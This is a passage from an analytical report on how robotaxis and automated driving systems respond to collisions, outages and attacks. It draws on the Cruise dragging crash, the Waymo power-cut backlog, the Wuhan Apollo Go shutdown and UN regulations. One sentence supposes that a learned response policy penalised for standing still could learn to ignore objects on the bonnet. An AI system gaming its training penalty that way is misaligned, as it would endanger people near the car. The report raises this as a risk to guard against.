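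| −0.78 s | The pedestrian landed 6.5 m ahead, but the software tracked her only intermittently | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 s | Something occupied the space ahead | Began to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | A collision, which it classified as a side impact | Hit her at 30 km/h and kept braking |
| 1.78 s | The car was not yet in an acceptable stopping place | Stopped for a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over |
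| 5.8 s | One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others | Began to stop again |
| 8.8 s | No new finding | Came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The software had to classify the collision before it could choose a response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

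The software's failure to recognise the pedestrian made no difference at this stage. Exponent found that it treated every object as a possible person unless the object was a vehicle or similarly large. But the software misjudged where the impact was, because it relied on the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. By then, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it rated a side impact as less severe and chose to pull over.

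A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed there despite the wrong classification.

A separate check for malfunctions ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body disturbed the left rear wheel, and the software interpreted the mismatch between the wheels as a loss of driving capability. In the motorway example, a failed sensor, an attack or ice could cause a mismatch like this. Here the cause was a trapped person, and the response to a supposed malfunction happened to be the right one. Without that response, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 m).

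Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Each component apparently worked as designed, so a detector looking only for broken parts would have found nothing before the wheel mismatch. Exponent describes the model that predicted other road users' movements as deep learning. It describes the response after a collision using thresholds and severity levels, which suggests a written rule, but redactions hide much of the detail.

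Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. To avoid any contact, it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, at about the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warnings. It had tracked her as she stopped in a traffic lane, and its own predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her. But the planning software checked only whether she or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The car could have slowed down then without knowing where she would land.

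### Staying put until someone has looked

The car could have stayed still after the impact. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified, and that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian or cyclist is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it.

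The earlier test for responding to alarms can be adapted to this choice. Let q be the probability that someone is trapped, D the harm done by driving on, and w the harm done by blocking the lane a little longer. The car should wait if

qD > w.

If D is 1,000 and w is 1, both invented values, waiting is better whenever q is above 0.1%. The software was already treating the object it had hit as a possible person, so a probability that low was not justified.

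Waiting would have helped only if the staff had then understood the situation. One operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Even so, the remote team described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise did not raise its severity rating to the highest level until two hours after the impact. A 14-second video that the car sent after three minutes showed the collision but not the dragging. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews reached the scene and asked the staff through the car's communication link to keep it stationary.

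Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have made the car quick to clear the lane because robotaxis had attracted criticism for blocking traffic. If so, the designers gave too much weight to a visible, frequent problem and too little to a rare one with much worse consequences. He also recommends assuming that both investigation reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### What the recall changed

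California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to update the software that detects a collision and selects the response.

Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain whether the update located impacts more accurately or just made the car less likely to pull over. Locating impacts more accurately would help when the sensors still had a usable view of the person. Making the car less likely to pull over could also protect someone the sensors had missed, but it would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions. The map error does not appear in the filing.

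After about three weeks of simulations and reviews of driving data, Cruise estimated that the software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions occur independently, the probability of at least one in 5 million miles is 1 − e^(−5/100), or about 5%, at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and 1 − e^(−5/10), or about 39%, at one per 10 million. The crash is therefore compatible with Cruise's estimate and fits the higher rate better, but a single event cannot narrow the range much further.

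### A power cut and a queue of questions

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars had a suitable rule, which was to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. However, a car sometimes sends remote assistance staff a request to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a sudden increase in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting for answers, which added to the congestion.

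As the power cut continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo resumed operations a day later, according to Cyprus Mail.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but their success rate is unknown because Waymo did not report how many crossings led to a delay, how long the delays lasted or how many staff were on duty. Fortune (2026) puts the San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars and reports that the stoppage impeded emergency vehicles.

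### Why a check for one car can fail for a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 20 remote assistance staff each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. Suppose also that during a power cut, each car drives for an average of ten minutes before it meets a signal that makes it ask for confirmation, then stands still until it gets an answer.

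If there are N cars on the road and the staff are fully occupied, each car receives an answer once every N/40 minutes on average. It spends ten of those minutes driving and waits for the rest:

W = N/40 − 10

The wait cannot be shorter than the half minute needed to answer, so the formula applies only when it gives more than that.

| Cars on the road | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
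| 200 | 0.5 minutes | About 10 |
| 400 | At least 0.5 minutes | At least 20 |
| 800 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 1,600 | 30 minutes | 1,200 |

With 400 cars, the staff are almost at full capacity, so a random cluster of requests would cause longer waits. With 800 cars, half the fleet is standing still. The cars follow the same rule in every row, and each request is as reasonable as it would be if the car were alone.

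On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. If each of the 800 cars requested help once every two hours, the same staff would receive fewer than seven requests a minute and would be free more than 80% of the time. A power cut removes this spare capacity because many cars need help at once, so an operator that planned its staffing around ordinary days could easily overestimate how much it had.

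The delay caused by requesting help therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting it. A response policy that treats each car separately doesn't account for this. In the simple test p > c/L, it would base c on a half-minute delay when the actual delay might be ten minutes.

Stopped cars can also delay each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that images from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a blockage, staff might have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently. A first-come, first-served queue could answer a car that still has no room to move.

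A different response might have prevented some of the obstruction. Where there is room, a car could pull over to the kerb before asking, so that fewer vehicles are stuck behind it. It could also wait a set time for an answer, then cross cautiously under the four-way-stop rule. This would keep traffic moving, but the car might then cross when a person would have told it to wait.

### Waymo's changes and the criticism

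Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Software updates would give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also planned to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate further with the city and update its training for emergency crews.

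In the invented example, if each of the 800 cars sent half as many requests, most of the ten-minute wait would disappear. But staff would also check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo did not report how often staff had corrected a car at a dark signal, which would show how much those checks had improved safety. Its later remedy for closed freeway lanes relied more on remote assistance in construction zones, so keeping the number of requests manageable remains important.

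Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should regulate remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail. She wants companies to have backup remote staff ready for a catastrophic failure. In the example, doubling the staff to 40 would bring the 800-car queue under control, but a fleet of 1,600 would need about 80 staff.

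Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, called the power cut "just a shot across the bow" and argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can deal with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and disrupt radio links as well as switch off traffic lights. If cars could no longer reach remote staff, adding more staff would not help.

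Both researchers want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. The calculation supports this, because a rule can work well for 200 cars and fail for 800 with the same software. The threshold would have to account for staffing and how often cars need help, since a larger fleet that seldom needs help could have a shorter queue.

In his study of the Cruise crash, Koopman argued that a safety driver in each car would probably have prevented or reduced many earlier mass strandings. Cars with safety drivers don't have to queue for help, because the number of drivers grows with the fleet. But putting a driver in every car removes much of the commercial reason for a driverless service.

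### The shutdown in Wuhan

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that its cars had stopped in the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reported the police's preliminary finding that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars.

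| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Cars stop across the city, including on elevated ring roads |
| 1 April | Police announce their preliminary finding; Apollo Go suspends its Wuhan service |
| 16 June | Drafters complete a national safety standard that covers lost communication |
| 3 August | News reports say that service has resumed in parts of Wuhan |

Some passengers were stuck in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The car doors opened, but getting out was dangerous. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

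It is unclear what the cars had detected. A screen in one car said that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in five minutes. About half an hour after another car stopped, an automated voice attributed the stop to a "network issue". Both messages could describe the same failure, but they suggest different judgements about whether stopping was the right response.

If the driving software had failed, stopping in the lane may have been the only option. If the cars had only lost contact with Baidu's servers, they might still have been able to reach a shoulder or an exit using their own sensors and computers. Brettin, Braun and colleagues simulated a lost radio link in a car that depended on a remote driver, but a car that drives itself should have more options.

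Later accounts favour lost communication as the cause but don't prove it. TechNode (2026) reported that analysts suggested a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop", designed without enough regard for the effect of many cars using it at once. A July commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blamed the shutdown on lost communication with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy, but named no source. In August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) also referred to a cloud system fault. None of these accounts cites a final official finding, so the police statement about a system malfunction remains the best-supported explanation. That statement is too vague to identify which decision was wrong.

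An adequate explanation must also account for the cars that kept running. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, while the Los Angeles Times refers only to hundreds. If the larger figure is right, about a tenth of the fleet stopped. Perhaps most of the others were parked, or the fault affected only some servers or software versions. Each would require a different repair.

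The shutdown also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help. One passenger said the car's emergency call button repeatedly disconnected him and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Staff in San Francisco could release a waiting car by answering it over the radio link, but in Wuhan someone had to reach the stranded cars through the traffic jams they had caused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Baidu had ten recovery crews and each needed 15 minutes per car. The last of 100 cars would have waited two and a half hours, rather than the five minutes promised on the screen.

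The draft national standard would require a car to choose a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. According to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026), Chinese authorities had suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, and the authorisations were in force again by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to three parts of Wuhan in August. 凤凰网 describes the four months before its return as a period of corrective work, but does not explain what Baidu changed in the cars' response to a lost connection.

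### Traffic cones as an attack

People can also trigger a cautious response on purpose, without access to a car's software or network. In the summer of 2023, before the Cruise crash, activists in San Francisco protested against the expansion of robotaxi services by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars. The cars typically stood still with their hazard lights on until someone removed the cone.

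The detector in such a car may have been right, since there really was an object on the bonnet, and it might have blocked a sensor or fallen into the road. The protesters exploited the car's response to the object, which was to stay still. Better object detection would not have prevented this, because the alarm was genuine even though the danger was small.

Teaching cars to drive off with a cone on the bonnet would create a more serious risk. In the Cruise crash, the pedestrian was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If the software mistook a person for a cone, a car following a rule designed to defeat protesters could repeat the mistake of moving before anyone had established where that person was. An agent trained with hundreds of harmless cones and a penalty for every minute it stood still might also learn to ignore objects on the bonnet.

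A safer policy would keep the car still and resolve the stop faster. Remote staff could use the cameras to check whether the object was a cone and whether anyone was near the car, then ask a passer-by to remove it or send a crew. This works for an isolated prank, but a coordinated protest could bring back the queue. Placing a cone takes seconds, while removing it may require a remote check and a visit, so a small group could stop cars faster than the operator could release them.

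## What regulation and human oversight require

The law contains a response policy for one type of automated driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. It specifies what makes the system call the driver, how long the system must wait, and how hard it may brake if the driver doesn't respond. Newer rules for driverless vehicles specify much less and mostly require manufacturers to show that their chosen responses are safe enough.

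### Ten seconds for the driver

A lane keeping system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited it to 60 km/h. The current version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes to reach a stopping place. Four later supplements cover matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. The summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to the timings or the braking limits.

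The system calls the driver with a transition demand:

| Cause | When the demand must come |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event |
| Roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detection |
| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| The driver leaves the seat | After more than one second |
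| The driver shows too few signs of being available | After 15 seconds of warnings at the latest |
| The data recorder stops working | Immediately |

In the motorway example, a car with a failed wheel-speed sensor would have to call the driver at once. At a steady 110 km/h, the sequence would be:

| Time since the demand | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car warns the driver and keeps driving |
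| 4 s at the latest | 122 m | The warning intensifies and includes vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | 306 m | The minimal risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights start |
| 17.6 s | 422 m | The car stops, if it has braked at 4 m/s² |

At this speed, the demand therefore has to come at least 422 metres before a planned event, unless the car slows down while it waits. At 130 km/h, the distance is 524 metres.

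The ten-second wait is a minimum, and the regulation sets no explicit maximum. A driver who falls asleep may have longer. The system judges whether the driver is available from signs such as blinking and head movements, and needs two positive signs from the previous 30 seconds. It could take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, warn for another 15 and then wait 10 more. In those 55 seconds, a car at 110 km/h would cover almost 1.7 km.

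The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a failure of the brakes. A single failed sensor normally doesn't count as severe. The manufacturer declares which severe failures lead to an immediate manoeuvre, and so decides one of the most important parts of the policy. The provisions on transition demands don't mention attacks, so false wheel-speed messages would trigger a demand only if the system treated their effect as a failure.

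### Braking, stopping and staying put

During the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may exceed this very briefly to alert the driver, or after a severe failure. Braking above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the system performs when gentler braking cannot prevent a collision. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs 93 metres to stop when braking at 5.0 m/s², so a stationary obstacle closer than that would justify full braking.

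Even the 4.0 m/s² limit allows harder braking than Brettin, Braun and colleagues simulated on an urban road. In their simulation, the car in front braked at 3.41 m/s², and many following drivers with a two-second reaction time hit it. The hazard lights may help those drivers react sooner, but the limit alone isn't enough to prevent such collisions.

The car must stop where it achieves "the greatest minimisation of risk" possible in the circumstances, and the regulation relaxes the rules for changing lanes to get there. In a normal lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s². In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the minimum gap to that vehicle falls from one second's travel to half a second's if the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane. These looser rules allow more risk to the traffic behind so that the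 faulty car can get out of the way.

After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system switches off and the car must not move again without manual input, but after an emergency manoeuvre the system keeps operating and may drive off by itself. This regulation did not apply to the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which stopped for a twentieth of a second and then moved off with a pedestrian underneath. A similar rule would have kept the robotaxi still only if its software had classed the stop as the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre.

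### Cyberattacks and software updates

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a cyber security management system, a set of processes for assessing risks and for monitoring, detecting and responding to attacks, including those on cars already on the road. An approval authority assesses the processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The cars must have measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide data for forensic analysis. The manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year.

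The regulation doesn't specify what a car must do in the first second after an alarm. Passive responses, such as logging, can satisfy the duties on monitoring and forensic data. Prevention needs active measures, but the manufacturer decides whether the car isolates a control unit, slows down or stops. The manufacturer must also deal with threats within a reasonable time, which the regulation doesn't define in hours or days. Both a response system inside the car, such as REACT, and a security operation centre could therefore be part of a compliant design.

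UN Regulation No. 156 requires similar processes for software updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects safety or any approved system. If the update changes an approved system in a way that affects its approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority that approved it. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering and record which software each vehicle has. If a wireless update fails partway, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. For lane keeping systems, the software relevant to the approval has an identification number.

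These rules fit a learned policy that stays fixed between updates, because engineers can collect data from the fleet, retrain the policy, test it and release it under a new number. They fit badly if each car keeps learning by itself. If 1,000 cars left the factory with the same policy and each continued training on its own alarms, a year later there could be 1,000 different policies under one number, and the authority would have assessed none of them. Regulation No. 156 also describes an update as a package that brings software to a new version, which does not fit a car that adjusts its own policy.

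REACT also changes after approval, because it lowers the ratings of responses that fail and applies random factors to its weights. But the possible ratings and the range of the factors are known in advance, so an authority could examine the extremes before the car goes on sale. There is no similarly short list of extremes to examine for the parameters of a neural network.

The Netherlands proposed a different solution in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation. The authority would oversee these processes rather than approve each model update, so corrections could reach cars sooner. Even with good processes, however, manufacturers can miss an update's side effects. Waymo's problem with school buses, for example, appeared after an update to a different part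 of its software.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for a regulation on automated driving systems in general, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

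Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical foundation as the UN regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is instead a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into law.

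Both texts cover systems with a driver on standby as well as driverless vehicles. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For the wheel-speed alarm, one claim might be that the car can brake safely after false messages. The argument could be that the detector flags the conflicting wheel speeds and the car switches to an estimate from other sensors. The evidence might come from simulations, track tests and driving on public roads.

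The comparison with a human driver is more useful for judging how a vehicle drives than how it defends its network. A careful driver who cannot trust the car slows down and looks for a shoulder, so assessors can compare the vehicle's response with that. But drivers never decide whether to isolate a control unit or filter its messages, so assessors would have to judge those responses by their effect on the car's motion.

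Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global text, but the draft's test tables now include some numbers. A May proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) set the deceleration in a fallback test at 4 m/s², the same as the limit for lane keeping systems. The fallback provisions use the newer term "mitigated risk condition". In September, three months after the vote, the United Kingdom was still listing open questions about the term's definition, how to assess the risk of a stop, and what obligations apply afterwards.

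Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when needed. SAE pointed out in April, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, that the draft did not require a report if the vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place or if conflicts with other traffic occurred on the way. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a Wuhan ring road could count as having completed its fallback. A dangerous stop might therefore go unreported unless it led to a collision, which might still have to be reported under another heading.

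The June changes to the global text also require images to be recorded from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Cruise crash, such a recording triggered at the moment of impact would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest.

### Remote staff in national rules

The United Kingdom has proposed sorting remote work into four categories for the UN texts. In remote termination, staff disable an automated driving feature until someone lifts the ban. In remote fleet management, they observe the vehicles. In remote assistance, they give information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and in remote driving, they take over the driving. The United Kingdom also suggests possible new requirements for vehicles that expect remote support and don't get it, as happened to some Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut.

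According to Sidley, the United States had no federal rule governing the safety of automated driving systems as of March 2026. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can still demand a recall when a vehicle's response proves dangerous. It is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It is taking comments until July 2027.

California's Assembly Bill 1777 goes further. From July 2026, it requires operators of driverless cars to give emergency crews a way to talk to remote staff from beside the car. If officials declare an area off limits, the operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This deadline applies to people at the company, and the cars need a response that can meet it.

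Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates vehicles by whether someone on board can take over. If someone can, the rules for the vehicle must cover how it requests a takeover and what it does if that person doesn't respond. For journeys without such a person, the Act provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. The government planned to put the full scheme into effect in 2027.

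GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that China told the UN working party its national regulation would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that set a minimum of one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis. In the earlier example of a power cut, 20 staff faced 800 cars, and half the fleet stood still. The Chinese ratio would require 267 staff, who could answer about 530 requests a minute, while the cars would send about 80. Employing that many staff would give up much of the saving from removing drivers.

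### What a person can decide, and when

| Time available | People involved | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Months or years before release | Engineers and approval authorities | Which responses the car may use, under what conditions and for how long |
| Milliseconds after an alarm | Nobody | Nothing; only decisions made earlier apply |
| Seconds to minutes | A driver or remote staff | Whether to take over, confirm an unusual manoeuvre or let a stopped car move |
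| Days to years after an event | Analysts, investigators and regulators | Whether the response was right and what to change |

Requiring a person to approve each response would delay the response to an attack by that person's reaction time, even if the radio link were perfect and no other requests were waiting. REACT selected a response in about 30 milliseconds, and the agent on Toyota's testbed decided whether to block each message. In the one second a person might need to approve a block, a CAN bus carrying 500,000 bits a second could transmit up to 4,000 more messages of 125 bits, and a car at 110 km/h would travel 30 metres.

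People can instead approve limits in advance. They might allow the car to switch to another sensor immediately or isolate a non-critical unit for a few minutes, but forbid it to restart the brake controller while moving. These limits are easier to inspect than a trained network, and they apply whichever response the network selects.

Temporary responses let the car act first and a person decide soon afterwards whether the measure should stay. How soon matters for the choice itself. Let r be the cost per minute of keeping a temporary response in place and t the number of minutes until someone reviews it. The total cost c in the earlier test is then rt, and the response is worthwhile if

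p > rt/L.

If r is 2 and L is 1,000, a review after 5 minutes gives a threshold of 1%, while a review after an hour gives 12%. With faster review, the car can respond to weaker alarms. If nobody reviews the response in time, cancelling it could expose the car to an attack that is still under way. It would be better for the car to move to a safer driving state, such as a lower speed or a stop on the shoulder.

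A driver or remote assistant can help when there are at least several seconds to respond. Regulation No. 157 gives the driver ten, more than the 4 or 7 seconds in the experiment that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite. Canada and several European countries also want the newer UN texts to make the handover gradual, with the system reducing its control as the driver takes over and increasing it again if the car becomes unsafe. The driver must also pay attention. The FIA, a motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers may mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and watch the road less.

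Live oversight of a stopped car also works only if the car, unlike the Cruise robotaxi, stays still until remote staff have looked.

Override rights also need limits. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver can take control by steering or by braking harder than the system, but the system may reduce or suppress driver input that is about to cause a collision. An attacker who gained access to remote termination could stop a whole fleet, so the command needs strong authentication. The car should respond by finding a suitable place to stop, unless continuing would be more dangerous.

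Logs make later review possible, but their content depends on their purpose. The recorder that Regulation No. 157 requires is meant to show how the system and the driver interacted. To judge a response policy, investigators would also need a record of the alarm, the detector's confidence in it, the available responses, the one chosen, the software version and, for REACT, the random factors.

Review can begin before a crash happens. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on warning indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators could reveal, before an accident, that a response policy often leaves too little space. But a score for recognising crashes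 doesn't measure how well an indicator recognises bad responses to an alarm.

### Prescribed manoeuvres or proven outcomes

Regulators disagree about how much of a response policy the law should specify. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A prescribed manoeuvre can be wrong in an unforeseen situation. For example, driving on for ten seconds may be appropriate after a sensor fails on an open motorway, but not after a steering unit is compromised. Performance-based requirements also let manufacturers use new methods, including learned ones, if they can show that the result is safe.

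The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), commenting on an earlier EU draft, argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it. It also objected that the draft required a minimal risk manoeuvre at the edge of a vehicle's operating conditions but didn't adequately provide for checking it. The newer UN regulation has a similar weakness. A British review in September 2026 found that some of its requirements had no matching assessment, and vice versa.

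An outcome is also hard to prove when the dangerous event is rare. Cruise estimated how often its recalled software could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury, but the estimate spanned a factor of ten, too wide a range to support a confident decision. A prescribed limit is much easier to test, because an inspector can measure on a track whether a car brakes at 4 m/s² and stays still after stopping. Passing that test doesn't show that stopping was the right choice, however.

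US law adds a practical obstacle to the outcome-based approach. Sidley notes that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which the safety-case method is not. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles supplement performance requirements and tests with manufacturers' safety documentation.

Combining legal rules with a manufacturer's safety case seems the better way to regulate learned response policies. The law can fix the parts that other people rely on, such as braking limits, warning lights, staying still after a collision and how quickly someone must answer. The manufacturer can then choose among the remaining responses and justify its choice in the safety case. This works only if the authority can reject a weak safety case and reports from the road include stops that the vehicle completed in the wrong place.

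## How far a learned response policy can be tested and verified

A manufacturer that wants to use a learned response policy must show in its safety case that the policy is safe. So far, the evidence comes from research prototypes, and the table compares four of them. REACT selects a response using scores instead of a trained policy, but it also has to choose what to do after an alarm.

| System | Inputs | Responses | Assumed detector | Compared with | Tested on |
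|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACT | Source, target and outcome of the attack; vehicle speed | 33 responses for computers and networks | Always correct | Its own three selection methods | Two attack scenarios on a Raspberry Pi |
| CAN bus agent | Type of attack | Five defences or none | Nearly 97% accurate | Random defence, no defence | Simulated trips |
| THeMIS agent | States of the components and the vehicle | Switch on, switch off, do nothing; later three corrections | Always correct | Random choice | Two simulators and a military vehicle |
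| RAIL | Driving data and three warning signs | Steering, braking and speed shields, mixed with the driving command | Its own warning signs | Other learning methods, a human driver, fixed shields | Two driving simulators |

These results don't show which system is best, because each system had a different task. RAIL can brake but can't isolate a control unit, while the CAN bus agent can block an attacker but can't brake. Hamad and colleagues knew of no complete system to compare with REACT.

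A shared test would therefore have to measure what happens to the car. Yoon and colleagues list some suitable measures, such as the share of the route completed and a score for traffic violations. The test would also have to give every system the same alarms, including false ones.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a detector checks network traffic in short windows. It catches 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of normal windows, and one window in 10,000 contains an attack. A million windows then contain 100 attacks, of which 97 raise an alarm, while the other 999,900 windows produce 29,997 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

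p = 97/(97 + 29,997) ≈ 0.32%.

With the invented costs from the wheel-speed example, p has to exceed 1% to justify isolating the control unit and 30% to justify stopping in a motorway lane. It is below both thresholds, so the car should do neither. The detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 1% to justify isolating the unit, and to about 0.02% to justify stopping, while the detector still caught 97% of attacks.

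One attack window in 10,000 is also a high rate, because at ten windows a second it means an attack about every 17 minutes. If a car drove 300 hours a year and only one window in that time contained an attack, p would be about 0.0003%.

A detector's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Yoon and colleagues' figure of nearly 97% counts missed attacks and false alarms together, and it depends on how many attacks the test data contain. If one window in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

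Repeated alarms are stronger evidence. If errors in different windows were independent, each further alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by 97/3, or about 32:

| Alarms in a row | Probability of an attack | Active responses worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | None |
| 2 | 9.5% | Isolation |
| 3 | 77% | Isolation or stopping |

But errors are often not independent. A wheel that slips on ice for a second can cause ten false alarms in a row, and the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first. A camera-based speed estimate would be more useful than another alarm from the same wheel, because ice doesn't affect it in the same way.

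False alarms affect training too. An agent trained only on genuine attacks is never penalised for responding to a false alarm, so it will probably respond too readily on the road. Including false alarms at a realistic rate would fix this, but only one alarm in about 310 would be genuine, so the agent would need about 310,000 alarms to practise on 1,000 attacks.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

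Even with a perfect detector, the policy could choose badly. Suppose it fails with the same probability f in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, engineers need enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total. In the realistic THeMIS simulator, where a run takes one to two minutes, the testing time would be:

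| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 to 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 to 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 to 1,000 hours |

Madsen and colleagues report each agent's average over three test runs. Even if an agent succeeded in all three, that would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

Simulated trials are easy to produce, but they may not count as road trials. If a simulator leaves out the delay in a vehicle's tracks, three thousand runs of it provide no evidence about that delay. The runs are independent samples from the simulator, but they all share its errors.

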